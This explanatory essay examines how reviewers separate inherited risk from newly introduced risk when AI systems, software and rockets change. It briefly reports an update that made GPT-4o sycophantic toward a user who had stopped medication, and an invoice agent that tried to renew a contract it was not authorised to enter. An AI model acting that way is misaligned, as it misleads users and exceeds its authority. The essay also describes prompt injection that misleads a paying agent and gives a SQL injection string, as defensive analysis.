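# Inherited and newly introduced risk in the review of changes to AI systems

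## What is judged when only the change is reviewed?

Developers change AI systems far more often than they build new ones. Safety reviewers usually compare the new version with the earlier one, called the baseline, and judge the difference. This separates inherited risk, which was already present in the baseline, from newly introduced risk, which would not exist without the change. Security tools, laws and AI companies' release procedures all make this distinction in some form, and as a rule only newly introduced risk can stop a change.

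### The parts that change

An AI model is a program that developers train on data instead of writing by hand. In pre-training, developers feed a model massive amounts of text, pictures or audio for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This produces a base model, which developers then refine for particular uses. One way to refine it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific dataset. A company that fine-tunes a base model on legal contracts starts with everything the base model learned, including any flaws. A model update is a new version of a model that people already use, and providers often replace the old version without changing the name.

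*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or content filters. An AI agent makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or acting on the web. In practice, an agent consists of a model, written instructions, tools the model can use, and ordinary code connecting them. A developer can change any of these without changing the rest, so "the change" may be a retrained model or one sentence in the instructions.

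Programmers usually propose changes to code in a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project (a separate line of work) into another. Colleagues can discuss the proposal before it is merged. They first see the diff, the list of lines added and removed. AI now writes many of these proposals. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months, during which the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%.

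The baseline for a pull request is the code as it stood before. For a model update it is the previous version, and for a fine-tuned model it is the base model. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an example of inherited risk. Engineers on TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, were reorganising its encryption code, and the company's AI reviewer found an old bug in the code next to it. The bug silently wiped the store of encryption keys every time the system synchronised. Had the engineers' own change created the bug, it would have counted as newly introduced risk, with exactly the same consequences for anyone storing data. (Some risks fit neither label, because they arise only when a change meets a flaw already present.)

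### Two tests

Let R(before) be the risk of the baseline and R(after) the risk once the change is in place. A reviewer can apply an incremental test, with a margin m:

R(after) − R(before) ≤ m

or an absolute test, with a limit L:

R(after) ≤ L

Suppose the margin is 1 and the limit is 5. A change that would lower a system's risk from 6 to 5.5 passes the incremental test, because risk goes down, but fails the absolute test, because 5.5 is still above the limit. A change that would raise another system's risk from 1 to 3 fails the incremental test, because the increase of 2 exceeds the margin, but passes the absolute test, because 3 is below the limit. The incremental test is therefore stricter than the absolute test for systems with low baseline risk and more lenient for those with high baseline risk.

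If a reviewer blocks the change from 6 to 5.5 and the old version stays in use, people are left with a risk of 6 when they could have had 5.5. An absolute test makes sense here only if somebody can also withdraw the old version, or if the developer responds to the refusal with a bigger fix. One of the main arguments for judging changes incrementally is that a reviewer who holds every change to the absolute limit will sometimes block improvements.

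Regulators outside AI have used both tests for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* (2015) distinguishes a "ceiling", the maximum allowable concentration of an air pollutant, from an "increment", the maximum allowable increase. The increment is meant to keep areas with clean air from deteriorating to the ceiling. Such an area corresponds to the system in the example above that would go from 1 to 3.

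The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, joins the two tests in a single rule. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to the terms on which a nuclear plant holds its licence. One of its measures of risk is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of reactor operation that damage the reactor's core. On that measure the guide sorts changes as follows:

- A change that clearly lowers the frequency satisfies this part of the review.
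- If the increase is under one in a million per year, the NRC will consider the change without a calculation of the plant's total.
- If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the NRC will consider it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is under one in 10,000.
- The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase.

The permitted margin depends on the baseline only when the increase is large enough to matter. But if there are signs that a plant's total risk is considerably above one in 10,000, the operator may have to show why it should not be reducing the risk instead, even when the increase is tiny. The NRC describes all these boundaries as approximate and applies a parallel set to large early releases of radioactive material.

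Nuclear engineers have an agreed quantity to use for R. A reviewer of an AI system more often has a collection of test scores, each with some sampling error, and must decide what "no worse than before" means. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) distinguishes three rules for releasing an update. Let ε be the largest drop in score, from the old version to the new, that the reviewer will tolerate. The first rule is to release the update if the measured drop is no bigger than ε. The second, which the paper calls "no detected harm", is to release it unless the test demonstrates a drop bigger than ε. The third and most demanding, which statisticians call non-inferiority, is to release it only if the test demonstrates that any drop is smaller than ε.

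Blocking an update only when harm is proven leads to very different decisions from releasing it only when non-inferiority is proven. In the paper's example, the new version is truly worse by 0.20, four times the tolerated drop of 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. A reviewer who waits for proof of harm releases this worse model about 56% of the time, compared with about 0.08% for a reviewer who requires proof of non-inferiority. These figures assume normally distributed errors and do not come from real upgrades. But the formulas imply that, under the "no detected harm" rule, a harmful update is more likely to pass when the measurement is noisier, so a developer can improve its chances of approval by testing less.

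### Why reviewers look only at the change

The most obvious reason to review only the change is volume. The company that He and colleagues studied had about 6.5 million lines of code by 2026, up from about 4 million in 2024, and its developers opened 196,212 pull requests in the period, or about 7,000 a month. Reviewers could not reread all the code for each one. Even reviewing only the changes has become hard. After the company set out to double its output with AI, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, but people reverse only the mistakes they notice. Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), reporting fatigue and reviews that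 are shallow or skipped.

Automated review is faster but still costs money. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the tool that found the TrueNAS bug, gives averages of 20 minutes and $15 to $25 per review. At that price, reviewing 7,000 pull requests a month once each would cost $105,000 to $175,000. Those reviews would cover the changes, with the surrounding code read only as context.

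Older tools that follow fixed rules need much less computing time, and experience with them suggests that this is not the main obstacle. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes two programs, Zoncolan and Infer, that look for bugs in code without running it. Zoncolan could analyze more than 100 million lines in under 30 minutes. Infer needed about 15 minutes for a single change and could take over an hour for a whole app. At first, Facebook's engineers ran Infer every night on the entire Android codebase, picked out 20 to 30 issues and assigned them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost none of those developers acted on them. The engineers then had Infer comment on each change during code review, reporting only new issues, and developers fixed over 70% of what it reported.

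The nightly trial was small and uncontrolled, but the analysis and its false alarm rate were the same in both cases, and a jump from near zero to 70% is hard to attribute to chance. Facebook's developers had two explanations. A report about other code forces a person to switch from one problem to another. Old bugs are also hard to assign, because whoever caused one may have left the company.

Reporting existing bugs in a review also raises a question of fairness to the person making the change. Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews proposed changes ("patches") to the Linux kernel, reads the surrounding code as well as the patch. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Exelbierd (2026) sorted 466 of its findings by searching for telltale phrases. About 9% concerned bugs that the patch had not introduced. These findings all fell in 19% of reviews, where they made up an average of 28% of the text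 and added roughly 19 lines. About one contributor in five therefore became, in Exelbierd's words, "the person who has been told about" somebody else's mistake.

The true share of old bugs may be higher. A reader commenting on *Exelbierd* (2026), a notice of the post on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that the method identifies a bug as old only when Sashiko describes it as old.

### A baseline that belongs to nobody

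These are all reasons not to hold the author of a change responsible for the baseline, but they don't justify leaving no one responsible for it, which can easily happen. In the discussion on LWN, the kernel developer Paul McKenney wrote that unrelated bugs still need fixing, though perhaps not by the person who submitted the patch, especially if that person is a newcomer. That seems right, but it leaves no one assigned to fix them.

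Review tools can be designed to treat inherited bugs differently from new ones. Anthropic's code reviewer gives each finding one of three severity levels: "Important" for bugs to fix before merging, "Nit" for minor ones, and "Pre-existing" for bugs that the pull request did not introduce. The first two levels reflect how serious a bug is, while the third reflects only when it arrived. An old bug that destroys encryption keys therefore gets the same grey notice as an old bug that hardly matters. No finding blocks a merge by default. A team can set up its own block using the tool's counts, and the documentation recommends using the count of "Important" findings to decide whether something needs fixing before the merge.

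The baseline can also go unmeasured. An incremental test needs only the difference between two risks, and people can often estimate a difference without knowing either total. The NRC openly allows this when it waives the calculation of total risk for very small increases. In *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, the legal scholar John-Mark Stensvaag reviewed the first 30 years of the American air pollution programme and concluded that officials ran it in a way that avoided establishing baseline concentrations at all. Without a figure for R(before), nobody can tell whether an increase of 1 is added to 1 or to 6, or notice when small increases have added up to a large one.

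A company can review new changes without neglecting old bugs. Facebook assigned the old bugs to security engineers rather than to the people submitting new changes. Its Zoncolan tool commented on new code, but it also had a separate interface where the engineers could go through every alarm in the codebase and open a task for the product team when an issue was serious enough.

### The same question for model updates

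Governments face a version of this problem with AI models. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article by researchers at The Future Society, a civil-society organisation, appeared on the OECD's AI policy site but is not an official OECD view. The researchers reviewed 143 changelogs, which are developers' notes on what is new, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. They judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that can spread through the many products built on one model. Only 4.8% concentrated on safety and security.

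The 61.1% is the share of updates that were of a kind that might raise risk, and it gives little indication of how many did. The researchers sorted updates into eight types and matched each type to sources of risk named in EU rules, but they did not measure the risk of any model before and after an update. New features, better capabilities and wider availability all count, so the list includes the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones, even though such a launch need not alter the model. There is a case for counting it, since more users means more people exposed to whatever flaws the model has.

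The article proposes matching the scrutiny to the update. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms would require a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements could have a simplified assessment or none, and regulators would encourage updates that improve safety. The rationale is that a developer need not start the assessment from scratch if an update neither increases a model's capabilities nor weakens its safeguards.

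The researchers' leading example is a difficult case for this scheme. OpenAI had recently withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model sycophantic. When a user announced that they had stopped taking their medication, the model replied that it was proud of them. The article describes such a change in behaviour as inadvertent. The people preparing an update like that could see it as a minor improvement, and a scheme that sorts updates by their developers' intentions would then assign it to the light route.

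*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with US government agencies that use AI, proposes a different trigger for closer scrutiny. It agrees that full legal process for every minor adjustment "would freeze AI deployment", but proposes that agencies set a threshold in advance. Any update that changed outcomes by more than that threshold would presumptively need closer scrutiny, whatever its purpose. This would catch an accidental change, provided the agency was measuring the right outcome. However, someone would have to test every update to find out whether it exceeded the threshold.

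Both proposals take the version already in use as their baseline. That is reasonable if somebody assessed that version properly. If the assessment missed a flaw, an update that leaves it unchanged adds no risk, so neither proposal gives anyone a reason to look for it.

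## Can every risk be assigned to the change or to what came before?

The obvious way to separate inherited from newly introduced risk is to ask whether the risk would exist without the change. Courts similarly ask whether the victim would have come to harm in this way but for what the defendant did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this "but-for" test as the dominant test of factual cause in Anglo-American injury and criminal law. Applied to a review, this counterfactual test compares the changed system with the same system left alone.

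Suppose a company has an AI agent that answers customers' questions by reading web pages, and a developer proposes to give it a tool for making payments. Reviewers could find four kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Would the risk exist without the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched old flaw | The agent sometimes quotes out-of-date prices | Yes |
| New flaw | The tool pays twice after a network error | No |
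| Old flaw made reachable or more harmful | Text on a web page can already mislead the agent, and can now mislead it into paying | Only in part |
| Old flaw newly discovered | While testing the tool, someone notices that the agent's logs have always exposed customers' addresses | Yes |

The out-of-date prices are inherited risk and the double payments are newly introduced risk. The exposed addresses are inherited too, but a reviewer can easily count them as new because the estimate of risk goes up just when the change arrives. If the reviewer put the system's risk at 1 last year and measures 4 today, some of the difference may come from more thorough testing. Running today's tests on the old version would show how much of it does.

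Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues, in *How Bugs Are Born*, studied the origins of 116 bugs in two open-source projects, the search engine ElasticSearch and Nova, which manages virtual machines. For some of these bugs, no change in the project's own history was responsible. One ElasticSearch bug stopped people downloading plugins from GitHub. The code had been correct for about seven months, until GitHub changed its interface. The next change to ElasticSearch was then the first to show the bug, whatever that change was about. The researchers also tested four algorithms that trace a bug back from the lines that programmers modified to fix it, and the share of true positives never exceeded 63%.

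Agents depend on outside services in the same way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a connector, which links an agent to such a service, may be read-only today and gain the ability to write after an update. The company using the agent could then acquire a new risk even though none of its developers proposed a change.

### A payment tool meets unfiltered text

The risk that text will mislead the agent into paying is the hard one to assign. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably judge them by their source. An agent asked only to summarise a web page can therefore end up following instructions in that page.

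Let flaw A be that web text reaches the model unfiltered, and let change B be the payment tool. The following invented figures give the chance that the company loses a large sum in a year.

| | Without the payment tool | With the payment tool (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Web text filtered | 0% | 1% |
| Web text unfiltered (A) | 1% | 20% |

If an agent can read web pages but not make payments, an attacker might get it to recommend a fraudulent supplier. An agent that can make payments but not read web pages might pay the wrong bill by mistake. If the agent can do both, an attacker can write a web page that tells it to send money.

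If the unfiltered text was there first, adding the tool raises the risk from 1% to 20%, and the tool accounts for 19 points. If the tool was there first, letting in unfiltered text raises the risk by the same amount, and the text accounts for 19 points. The finished system is identical. Had the two risks simply added up, the total would have been about 2%, so about 18 points are interaction risk, which exists only because A and B are both present:

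20 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 18

Both the tool and the unfiltered text pass the but-for test, because removing either one would eliminate those 18 points. Courts can accept this result because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the common rule is that when two people's acts were each necessary for an injury, each is liable for all of it. But a reviewer who has to file every risk under either "inherited" or "new" has no category for the 18 points.

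The incremental test catches interaction risk if the reviewer compares whole systems, because R(after) − R(before) is 19 points. But a reviewer can easily test the payment tool by itself with harmless inputs instead, find a risk of 1% and approve the tool. This mistake is even easier to make if a scanner's baseline has hidden flaw A from the reviewer's reports.

### Dividing the 20 points

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among the parties that produced it. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, apply it to courts that must split damages among several wrongdoers. They start by requiring each party to pay at least the damage it would have caused alone, and at most the damage it added to what the others would have caused. In the agent example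 these limits are 1 and 19 points, and the court may choose any split of the 20 points that respects them.

The Shapley value selects one split by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have arrived. With two parties there are two orders:

Share of A = (1 + 19) / 2 = 10

Share of B = (19 + 1) / 2 = 10

Each share is 10 points, made up of the 1 point that the flaw or tool would cause alone and half of the 18 points of interaction risk. A judge may also weight the shares to reflect negligence. If the people responsible for the unfiltered text had known about it for a year, the judge could assign them more than 10 points, up to a maximum of 19.

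Where one injury aggravates another, Ferey and Dehez never charge the later party for damage that had already happened, but they let the court charge the earlier party for part of the added damage, since without the first injury there would have been nothing to aggravate. An incremental test instead charges the later party for the whole increase, which is the most that party could owe under Ferey and Dehez's limits.

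The Shapley value helps to settle who should pay after a loss, which is the purpose Ferey and Dehez had in mind. It's a poor guide to whether anyone should add the tool. Suppose the reviewer's margin is 12 points. Judged by its share of 10, the tool would pass, but switching it on would still raise the chance of a loss by 19 points. For that decision the reviewer needs the total risk under each option:

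| Option | Yearly chance of loss |
|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | 1% |
| Add the tool | 20% |
| Filter the text | 0% |
| Filter the text and add the tool | 1% |

Filtering the text while adding the tool leaves the risk unchanged, so the two changes together would pass an incremental test with a margin of zero. A reviewer could not learn this from the shares of 10 and 10. The reviewer would also have to weigh how useful the tool is, which the shares don't measure. Calculating the shares is also laborious, because it requires the risk of every combination of parts, and a system with ten parts has 1,024 combinations.

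The counterfactual test has the opposite problem when either of two flaws would be enough by itself. Suppose attackers already have one way to steal a customer database, with a 20% chance of success each year, and a change opens a second way that the same attackers could use equally well. The risk stays at 20%, so a test that counts only added risk would allow the change. Once both routes are open, closing only the old one would not reduce the risk either, so the people responsible for each route can blame the other. Courts reject this excuse and hold two culpable people liable when each did enough to cause the harm. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, extend their method to such cases, and here it would again assign 10 percentage points to each route.

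### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, no official body investigated the accidents, so information about AECL's software development is incomplete. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits and government files.

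AECL adapted the Therac-25's software from an earlier model, the Therac-6, and borrowed routines from another, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which could keep the beam off whatever the software did. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware.

In March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected the entry quickly enough to set off a bug. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. In April the same sequence of events killed a second patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, and they found that it depended on how fast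 she edited.

The University of Chicago had a Therac-20 that students used for training. Whenever a new class began, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the university, discovered that the same bug was responsible. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, which triggered the bug, but each time the hardware kept the beam off.

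The same bug belongs in two rows of the first table. It was an old flaw in both machines. Its discovery on the Therac-20 did not change the danger to patients, but on the Therac-25 the loss of the interlocks had made it lethal. Either correcting the bug or keeping the interlocks would have prevented the Tyler deaths. A reviewer looking only for new software faults would have had no reason to object to this bug.

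In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out any remaining software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, which meant assuming that the baseline was sound. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch, modified the machines and told users that its analysis showed at least a 100,000-fold improvement in the hazard rate. That figure cannot have included the editing bug, which AECL first reproduced in April 1986. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns, hospital staff did not believe she had received an overdose, partly because of the modifications.

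The editing bug explains the Tyler accidents but not necessarily the other four. Leveson and Turner think it is usually a serious mistake to attribute an accident to a single cause, and they found that fixing individual bugs did not make the Therac-25 safe. They also think a long record elsewhere does not make reused software safer, because "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

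### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's position and movement. That unit's software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

One part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly if they stopped it at the last moment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it.

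The alignment code calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit, which ran identical software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight information and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist.

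It is debatable whether Ariane 4 had a flaw. Its engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of failure. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the velocity variable on Ariane 4's flight path but not on Ariane 5's.

A diff of the guidance software would have shown a reviewer almost nothing, because the important change was to the rocket's flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit under the conditions of that trajectory. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals was feasible and would have exposed the failure.

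The Board recommended that engineers identify the assumptions in their code about the values it will receive, and check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use. Leveson and Turner similarly advise recording the reasons for design decisions, so that nobody accidentally undoes them. For the agent, such a record might be one line stating that unfiltered web text is acceptable only while the agent cannot spend money. Whoever proposed the payment tool would then know that it broke a condition of the earlier approval.

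### Who should own the risks that a change activates?

One could avoid the allocation problem by holding whoever makes a change responsible for every risk it activates. The common law's "thin-skulled man" rule is similar. A person who injures someone whose skull was already abnormally fragile is liable for the full injury, even if most people would have escaped it.

When a risk arises from a change combined with something that came before, there is a good practical case for assigning it to the change. The developer of the payment tool is about to act and can still check for problems, while whoever left the web text unfiltered may be working elsewhere. The programmers of the Therac-20 could hardly have checked their routines against a later machine without interlocks, but AECL could have done so when it built that machine.

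The legal analogy is limited, though, because the thin-skull rule applies to people who have already done something wrong, and adding a payment tool is not wrong in itself. The common law also usually releases the first party from liability when someone else later causes the harm deliberately and independently, as an attacker does by planting instructions on a web page. Reviewers can't rely on that exception, because anticipating attackers is part of their job.

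A more serious objection is that the rule discourages useful changes to flawed systems. The more hidden flaws a system has, the more its next developer risks being blamed for, so people will avoid the systems that most need work. The Ariane 5 case gives some support to this worry. The Board presumed that engineers had kept the useless alignment function because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. Holding them responsible for everything a change might set off would have given them another reason to leave it alone. People may also bypass the rule. OpenAI cautions that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives.

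A company can answer much of this objection by assigning the repair to someone else, as Facebook did with old bugs. Because the 19-point increase is real, the company can keep the payment tool switched off until the text is filtered, and have the team that runs the web reader do the filtering. The tool's developer still has to wait, so some of the discouragement remains.

Filtering may not work well enough anyway. In 2025 Willison wrote that nobody knew how to prevent prompt injection with complete reliability, and that stopping 95% of attacks would be a failing grade in web security. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore restricts the combination. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have no more than two of these properties:

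- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Meta's rule applies regardless of which property was added last. The travel assistant in Meta's example reads the web and has access to the user's private information, so a person must confirm before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. The developer of the payment tool could add a similar confirmation step without changing the web reader, which partly answers the objection about discouragement. But Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that the rule does not sufficiently protect against an agent's own mistakes.

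Some interactions create risk without an attacker. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI recommends reviewing each capability alone and in combination, and repeating the review when an agent gains new tools, data or autonomy.

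That requires someone who can see the whole combination. Users often connect tools from different suppliers themselves, and Willison points out that the suppliers cannot protect them when they do.

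## How do security scanners tell old findings from new ones?

A security scanner is a program that searches code for patterns that often indicate flaws. To tell old findings from new ones, it checks whether an earlier scan already reported each finding, which programmers call baselining. This check is a substitute for working out what would have happened without the change, which a scanner cannot do.

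They need it because the first scan of an established project usually produces more findings than anyone will fix. SpotBugs, a scanner for the programming language Java, reports thousands of warnings in a single version of the cloud toolkit JClouds, according to Li and Yang (2022), in *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings*. A company that blocked every change until that number reached zero would get little else done. With baselining, it does the following instead:

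1. Scan the version already in use and keep the list of findings.
2. Compute a fingerprint for each finding, a short identifier that should stay the same when the surrounding code changes.
3. Scan the new version and compute fingerprints in the same way.
4. Match the two lists.
5. Label each finding according to whether it has a match.
6. Block the change only if it has new findings.

Most teams also set a minimum severity for the last step. GitHub's check fails by default only for problems with a severity of "error", "critical" or "high", according to its *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests*.

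The standards body OASIS defines four labels for step 5 in the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), a file format that different scanners can use to report their findings. OASIS also suggests how bug-tracking software might respond to each label.

| State | In the baseline scan | In the current scan | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Not detected | Detected | Open an issue |
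| Unchanged | Detected | Detected, with no significant change | None |
| Updated | Detected | Detected, with a significant change | Edit the existing issue |
| Absent | Detected | Not detected | Mark the issue as resolved |

These states describe what the scans detected, which may differ from when a flaw arose. For example, the agent's logs had always exposed customers' addresses. If last year's scan missed this problem and today's scan finds it, its SARIF label is "new", although the logging has not changed.

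"Absent" is ambiguous too, because the programmer may have fixed the flaw or somebody may have switched off the rule that detected it. *Findings in CI*, part of the documentation for the scanner Semgrep, separates these cases. A finding is "fixed" if it disappeared because the code changed, and "removed" if, for example, someone disabled the rule or renamed the file. Removed findings do not count towards a team's fix rate.

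### Recognising the same finding twice

Line numbers are poor identifiers for findings, because adding one line at the top of a file changes the number of every line below it. OASIS asks for identifiers that, as far as feasible, stay the same for "logically identical" results and differ for distinct ones.

Semgrep builds its main fingerprint from the file's path, the name of the rule and the code that the rule matched. Its documentation gives an example in which the rule looks for two lines with anything in between:

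```
spcd.get("foo")
...
sink("foo")
```

A programmer can insert `c_1 = 5` between the two lines without changing the fingerprint. If the same pattern occurs several times in a file, Semgrep adds a number to tell the copies apart.

Ignoring the lines in between prevents many false alarms, but those lines can matter. Suppose one of them checks that the user is an administrator, so the security team has marked the finding as an acceptable risk. If a programmer later deletes the check, the fingerprint stays the same and the scanner still treats the finding as dealt with. The rule's author can prevent this by making the rule look for the check. SARIF's "updated" state would also suit this case, but only if the scanner's makers count the deletion as a significant change.

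SonarQube, a code-quality tool from SonarSource, matches current findings to earlier ones in several ways, according to SonarSource's *SonarQube analysis process* for version 2026.5. Two findings from the same rule match if the text of the line is the same, ignoring spaces. If the text differs, they still match if they have the same line number and message. The tool also allows for blocks of code that have moved within a file. The line-number test is useful after a small edit, but it could also match two different problems if a programmer replaces one dangerous database query with another on the same line.

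SARIF, the OASIS standard for static analysis results, lets each tool decide how to match findings between scans. A scanner can supply several partial fingerprints for each finding, and the software that reads them may treat two findings as the same if any, most, or all of their fingerprints match. Two programs that follow the standard can therefore label different findings as new.

Li and Yang tested how often matching fails in what they considered the best published method, by Avgustinov and colleagues. They applied it to the histories of four Java projects, using the scanners SpotBugs and PMD, and then checked 3,451 labels by hand. Of these labels, 1,445 marked a warning as new, but only 999 (69.1%) were correct. The other 446 warnings had been there before. Accuracy ranged from 31.9% for PMD's warnings on one project to 96.3% for SpotBugs' warnings on another. Of the warnings that the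 method labelled as removed, 63.7% had really gone.

Among the 1,174 mistakes in both groups, the most common cause was refactoring, such as renaming a method (437 cases). Extensive rewriting caused 285, and unstable names generated by the compiler caused 86. The remaining 366 came from code that had only shifted position. In one example, three similar statements on lines 201, 203 and 205 each had a warning, and a change elsewhere in the file moved them to lines 205, 207 and 209 without altering them. The method first looked for warnings with identical line numbers, so it paired the old third statement with the new first one. It then labelled the other two warnings in the old version as removed and the other two in the new version as new.

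Most of the errors were avoidable. Li and Yang's own tool, StaticTracker, detects renaming and compares all possible pairs before choosing a set of matches. On the same data, 92.9% of the warnings it labelled as new were new, compared with 94.9% on a fresh sample of 2,014 commits (saved sets of changes).

Li and Yang deliberately concentrated on the harder cases, the warnings that the method had labelled as new or removed, so it doesn't follow that scanners mislabel a third of all warnings. The vast majority of warnings don't change from one commit to the next and are easy to match. In one JClouds commit, 3,137 of 3,163 matches were exact.

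The study therefore counted only mistakes in which an old warning appears to be new or fixed. This annoys a developer who gets blamed for someone else's bug, but at least somebody looks at it. Its figures are much less informative about new flaws that a scanner mistakes for old ones. That error is worse for security because the change goes through without anyone being told about the flaw.

### A file, a commit or a date

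Tools also differ in where they get the baseline. The simplest design stores it in a file. With SecureScan, a small open-source scanner, a team runs one command to write all existing findings to a file, then adds that file to the project. Later scans report only findings that are not in the file. JetBrains's scanner Qodana has a similar option.

A developer could cheat by regenerating the file to include a new flaw. This is fairly easy to spot in SecureScan's file because its entries are sorted and have no timestamps. Identical scans produce identical files, and any added finding shows up in the diff when colleagues review the change. However, without timestamps, a reader has to check the project's history to learn how long a finding has been waiting.

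The second design needs no stored list, because the scanner compares the new code with an earlier commit. For each pull request, Semgrep scans the proposed code and then the baseline, which is the commit where the developer's branch split from the main branch. In an example from its documentation, the first scan covers 52 files and produces 60 findings, and the second covers only 4 files. The baseline moves forward as the project does, so a flaw merged last week is part of the baseline for this week's pull requests.

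A scanner can attribute other people's problems to a pull request if it compares the code with the wrong commit. JetBrains' *Qodana PR mode on Azure Pipelines* describes scans that failed because of problems in files the pull request had not touched. Qodana compared the code with the commit where the branch had split off, but Microsoft's Azure service had already combined the branch with the latest version of the project. The scanner therefore attributed everything other people had added since the split to the author of the pull request.

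Comparing each commit with the one before it would be worse, because a developer could get past a failed check by pushing another commit. The flawed commit would become the baseline, and the check would pass with the flaw still in place. A respondent named Ann pointed this out in the SonarQube forum thread *New Code on reference branch fails when compared to previous version*, after a user proposed something similar.

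SonarQube mainly uses dates. A team chooses what counts as "new code", and the default set of pass conditions, which SonarSource calls a quality gate, applies to that code only. SonarSource's *Quality standards and new code* lists four options for version 2025.3:

- code changed since the last version of the product
- code changed in the last 30 days, or another number up to 90
- code changed since a particular analysis
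- code that differs from a chosen branch

If a team sets the new-code period to 30 days, an issue left unfixed for that long counts as old code and the default gate ignores it. A team can therefore clear a failed check by waiting. SonarSource argues that concentrating on new code gradually improves the whole codebase, because people who add code usually change some old code too. That seems plausible for the parts of a project that people edit often, but the other parts don't benefit.

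Dating an issue by when its line last changed also means that a cosmetic edit can make an old problem look new. In the forum thread *Issue date is date of last modification of line*, a user reported that changing a line without fixing its issue gave the issue the current date, as though the user's branch had introduced it.

### When the flaw is half old and half new

All these designs have difficulty when the danger comes from old and new code together. Suppose a pull request adds a search page to a company's invoicing software:

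```
# forms.py (old, unchanged)
def invoice_note(request):
    return request.form["note"]

# search.py (added by the pull request)
from forms import invoice_note
note = invoice_note(request)
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE note = '" + note + "'")
```

The old function returns whatever a visitor typed into a form. The new code inserts that text into a database command. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the database treats part of the text as a condition that is always true and returns every invoice. Security engineers call the old function a source, because untrusted text enters the program there, and the new database command a sink, because the text can do harm there.

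Reading a form is normal, so most programmers would attribute the flaw to the new line. But a scanner can only report the flaw with confidence by following the text from one file to the other. According to Semgrep's *Perform cross-file analysis*, Semgrep does this in full scans but not currently for pull requests. The pull request could therefore pass, and a full scan could find the flaw after the merge. By then the flaw is part of the code with which Semgrep compares the next pull request, so it will count as inherited there, and no review will have reported it as new. The team can still find it by reading the results of the full scan.

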